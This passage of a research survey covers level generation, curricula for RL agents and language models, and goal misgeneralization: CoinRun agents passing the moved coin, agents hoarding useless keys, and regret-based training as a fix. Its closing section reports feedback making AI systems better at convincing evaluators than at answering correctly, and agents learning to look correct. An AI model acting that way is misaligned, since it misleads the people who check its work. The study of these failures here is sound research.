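The main test in *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR) used 200 training levels for each of the 16 Procgen games. PLR raised the average score on new levels by 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly at random, and the gains were statistically significant in 10 games. The score rose from 4.2 to 6.8 in Leaper and from 8.7 to 9.6 in Miner. Combining PLR with a method that alters the images during training increased the gain to 76%.

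PLR also moved gradually from easier to harder grid mazes, without any information about which were hard. On the harder version, PLR agents with 6,000 training levels did better on new levels than agents that drew uniformly from about 4 billion. So the choice of levels can matter more than their number, at least when most levels are too hard for a beginner. In Boulderdash, PPCG had stalled because the agents won too rarely to reach harder levels. PLR does not depend on wins, since any unexpected reward raises a level's score. But it can only choose among levels that the generator makes, so it would not help with a river on the starting row in Frogs if the generator never puts one there.

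### Language models and generated tasks

The game agents in these experiments started with random weights and learned everything from the game, whereas language models first learn from large amounts of text. By 2025, researchers were training language models further with reinforcement learning on generated problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, where a program can check the answer and give a reward.

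Some of this work adapts the difficulty much as PPCG did. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 problem generators. They trained a small language model in one experiment to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model that saw all lengths from the start, and did better on new words, including the longest.

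*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) built 400 problem generators and raised the difficulty of each one separately when the model solved at least 90% of that generator's hardest current problems. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing if all the answers are right or all are wrong. The model soon solved everything and stopped learning when the range of difficulty was fixed and low, while a very wide range made most problems too easy or too hard. Adaptive difficulty also beat a fixed range when the team trained four models on 256 generators at once.

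This benefit is more consistent than in 2018, when PPCG did worse than constant high difficulty in two of four games. The design of the problems may explain some of the difference. Zeng and colleagues made each harder problem contain the easier ones, as sorting eleven numbers includes sorting ten. In Solarfox, however, the easy levels seem to have taught agents to stay near the start. Zeng and colleagues cite Procgen and PLR but not the 2018 study, so they may have developed a rule like PPCG's independently.

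*RLVE* also reports a result that closely resembles overfitting to a generator. The team trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators and tested them on 50 other kinds of problem. Each increase in the number of generators improved the test results for all four models, so pretrained models still needed variety. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, but more problems of one kind did not make up for having fewer kinds.

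Models now seem able to gain more from a very small fixed training set than in 2018, when agents trained on a single Zelda level mostly did worse than random play on other levels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a mathematical language model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems including this one. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but its test results kept improving for more than a thousand steps. By step 1,860, when its MATH500 score peaked, its reasoning on the training problem had become a mixture of correct working and gibberish in several languages.

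The comparison has limits, because the language model could already do a lot of mathematics. Before this training, it could usually do all of the sail problem except the final cube root. Wang and colleagues also raised its MATH500 score to 63.4% just by encouraging more varied output, without rewarding correct answers. For some training problems, they thought that most of the gain might come from the model learning the expected answer format. Another model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained clearly less from one problem than from the full set. Training on one example seems mainly to bring out abilities that a model already has, and the 2018 networks had no such abilities to begin with. Pretraining also makes it harder to say which test problems are unseen, since the pretraining text may have contained very similar ones.

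In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), again including Bontrager and Togelius, tested language models on GVGAI games. At each step, the model received the rules in English and the map as a grid of characters, then chose a move. It had no practice on the game and, in the main test, no record of earlier moves. The May 2026 version covers nine models, each with 25 attempts at a game. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, won 76% of its Zelda episodes, and four others won none. A PPO agent that learned the game from scratch won 8%. These results show that a pretrained model can play Zelda levels without training on the game, but the PPO agent did not get the written rules, so pretraining is not the only difference.

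All nine language models lost every episode of Boulderdash, while a planning program won 56%. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may be out of date.

The benchmark also includes two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the same rules but different levels. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of episodes on the levels that Li and colleagues describe as generated, and 4% on a set made by people. They did not train the models on either set, and they note that the human-designed puzzles need longer plans and more care to avoid irreversible moves. A large drop between generated and human-designed levels can therefore come from difficulty alone, which may explain part of the 2018 drop in Zelda.

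## Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal, 2019 to 2026

An agent can score low on a new level because it plays badly, or because it plays well but pursues a different goal. Justesen and colleagues touched on this question in 2018 when they watched replays of their trained agents, though they did not test their impressions. In Zelda, PPCG agents reliably struck down or avoided enemies but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. The researchers could not tell whether the mazes were too tricky or the agents had "a lack of motivation towards the key and door". In Frogs, PPCG agents always headed for the goal, and the researchers suspected that this was easy to learn because the goal is at the top of the screen in every level. In Solarfox, PPCG agents stayed near the start, where the gems were in easy levels.

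The Zelda agents may simply have been collecting reward, since all but two of the points in a level come from killing enemies. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives two points per enemy in a similar game, while *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (2019) gives one point per kill in Zelda, but the enemies' total is the same either way. On the hard generated levels, an agent that killed every enemy and never touched the key would average 4.87 points, slightly more than the PPCG agents did. *Game Mechanic Alignment Theory and Discovery* (2021) describes a greedy search program that also chased the monsters in GVGAI Zelda and neglected the key and door, although it had no training levels to overfit to. If this explanation is right, the problem was the scoring, which rewards killing enemies more than winning the level.

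Frogs is different because agents earn reward only for reaching the goal. The goal is at the top of every level, so "go up" and "go to the goal" bring the same reward, and the scores cannot show which one the agents learned. Testing that would have required moving the goal. Whichever they learned, the goal's position does not explain why they lost on the human-designed levels, because it is at the top there too.

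### Two ways to fail

AI safety researchers had discussed such agents informally since at least 2016. According to Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Paul Christiano in 2018 separated "benign" failures, in which an agent stops behaving capably in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) as perhaps the first to draw the distinction explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues focused on mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one its designers specified. Langosco and colleagues made no assumption about the network's inner workings and looked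 only at how agents behave in new levels.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" was first posted in 2021, with "objective robustness failure" as its term for the problem. Unlike an agent with a capability failure, an agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts competently in a new level, but it gets little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. The low reward also distinguishes this problem from the exploitation of a badly chosen reward, where an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, as the Zelda agents perhaps did.

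To make "acts competently towards a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over the goals it might have. p_dev is the probability of the path if the agent is following some fixed rule d that maps what it observes to a move. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev, the policy has misgeneralized its goal.

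Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the walker was pursuing a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route, it gave 0.07. This was an easy test because the paths did not come from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose. In the games, they relied on watching what the agents did.

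They name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization:

1. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels. Otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences.
2. There must be a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in the new levels.

Even when both conditions hold, an agent may still learn the intended goal. The outcome depends on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that the agent can achieve more often.

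### Moving the coin

In their best-known experiment, they used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, far more than the 16,000 that had nearly closed the game's generalization gap in 2018. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

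Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When 2% of the levels were like this, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000, so the agents had plenty of chances to learn that the coin mattered. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end collected it somewhat more often than they would have hit an invisible coin by accident, so they did not ignore it completely.

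CoinRun's generator varies the platforms and obstacles, which prevents the memorization seen in 2018 and so satisfies the first prerequisite. But if every level has the coin at the end, training on more levels adds no evidence that the coin is the goal. Testing on new levels from the same generator would not reveal the problem either. Langosco and colleagues do not cite the GVGAI study, so its influence on them is at most indirect, through CoinRun and Procgen, whose developers did cite it.

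The agents could have learned to run to the right or to reach the wall behind the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, trained in the same run, had learned a different proxy for the coin. Its predictions were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic's predictions would therefore have been a poor guide to where the agent was going.

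The other experiments used mazes. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and agents still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. They also relied on the corner when the cheese had been anywhere within a region around it during training, unless that region was quite large. In a second maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem 89% of the time.

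In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless, but the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. They had learned to value keys, which were only a means to the reward, perhaps because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest.

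### Choosing levels by regret

If designers know that the coin is always in the same place during training, they can vary its position. In a complex game, nobody may notice which features always occur together, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether a training method could automatically find levels that separate them.

They sort levels by comparing the true goal with a proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, if the true goal is the cheese and the proxy is the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal. Only distinguishing levels can train the agent to pursue the cheese rather than the corner.

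Their method relies on regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the agent's return in that level. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes but in 90% of the mazes the agent meets later. For simplicity, assume an agent that heads for the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return later | Highest regret in any maze |
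|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In this example, a training run that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could end with either policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the optimum, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy and does badly when distinguishing levels become common. The theorem does not show how often training will produce such a policy.

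Their second theorem concerns minimax expected regret. Here an imagined adversary looks at the policy and picks the mix of levels with the highest average regret. Training then tries to make this worst case as small as possible. Against the corner policy, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the regret would be 1 instead of 0.01. If training has brought the worst case down to ε, then for any later mix Λ of the same possible levels

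average regret on Λ ≤ highest average regret on any mix ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent could lose at most 0.01 on average in the later mazes, no matter how often the cheese was away from the corner. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

No practical method has a perfect adversary, so the researchers tested two approximations. Both store high-regret levels and train on them. One is a version of Prioritized Level Replay that ranks levels by estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. The researchers compared both with domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed mix, much as PCG 1 did.

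In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomization produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all worked when 1% of levels did, and some worked with fewer. In another maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. There, domain randomization worked when only 1% of levels separated the two. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

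The regret-based methods did worst in a version of Keys and Chests. ACCEL was less reliable there than domain randomization when it estimated the best achievable return in a level from the highest return an agent had got in it. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the estimated regret is zero, so the method gives the level no priority for replay, although the true regret is two chests. When the researchers supplied the exact maximum, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in estimating regret, since designers of complex games will rarely be able to calculate the maximum exactly.

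PPCG also adapted levels to the agent, but its win-or-loss signal contains much less information than regret. In the example, an agent that heads for the corner would win 99% of the training mazes, so PPCG would raise the difficulty, but nearly all the harder mazes would still have the cheese in the corner. An occasional loss would lower the difficulty by 0.01, but PPCG would not record which maze caused it, whereas regret-based selection would store that maze and train on it again. PPCG also counts a loss on an impossible level like any other, although the true regret there is zero because no policy could have done better.

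Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions that may fail outside such games. The first is that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, including rare levels a designer may not have considered. The second is that training can reach such levels. If the training mix contains none, replay alone cannot find them, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. For this extreme case, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong one everywhere is also optimal throughout training. Even perfect training on those situations could therefore produce such an agent.

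### What agents come to prefer

Whether training produces such an agent depends on what the network learns most readily. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in generated mazes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. Each test maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

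The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, since they had never had to choose between two objects in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and assumed that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so there seems to be no simple rule about which feature matters more.

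Preferences from the first stage persisted after 3 million steps of training on a different object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's other feature, so swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preference. In any method that starts with easy levels, a habit rewarded there may likewise survive later training. The Solarfox agents that stayed near the start could be an example, but they never trained on the hardest levels under PPCG, so nobody knows whether they would have unlearned the habit there.

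### Objections and language-model agents

One objection is that any finite set of behaviour fits many goals, so naming the agent's "real" goal is guesswork. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain what they saw, but reply that a demonstration needs only one plausible proxy and that further tests can rule out alternatives, as the permeable wall test did. Researchers can also check by using a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree as the policy. Reading the tree showed that an agent trained with the goal always in the top right corner had not learned to look for the goal. The lava in that environment never moved either, so the agent may have memorized a route.

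The yellow gem case is different because nothing in training determined whether colour or shape was supposed to matter. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice a failure only if the designers wanted lines. The reward did not convey such an intention, but designers usually have one, and more varied training levels are one way to convey it.

Skill and goal can also be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division a sensible abstraction of behaviour, but it studies agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Such an agent may pursue a bad target because it misjudges its abilities, and the same error counts as a failure of both skill and goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition can still describe the resulting behaviour, but it does not identify the cause.

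Abdel Sadek and colleagues agree that this failure is similar to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happened to predict the right answer in training, but they are concerned with shortcuts in what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues argue that the difference matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. The orderly choices that Brown and Young found are some evidence that agents act with some competence in unfamiliar levels.

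The evidence of goal misgeneralization is less direct for language-model agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the idea with the coin experiment. A clear case would need a reward that was right throughout training and an agent that later worked competently towards something else. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may teach these agents to appear correct instead of completing the task, but if people reward answers that only look right, the reward itself is wrong. In a similar result, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as goal misspecification, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* also warns that over a long task, a small difference in objective can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Grading a model's intermediate reasoning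 steps may not catch an agent with the wrong goal, because it could take many steps that each look correct. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, the evidence for that method comes mainly from mathematics and concerns steps that can be checked one at a time.
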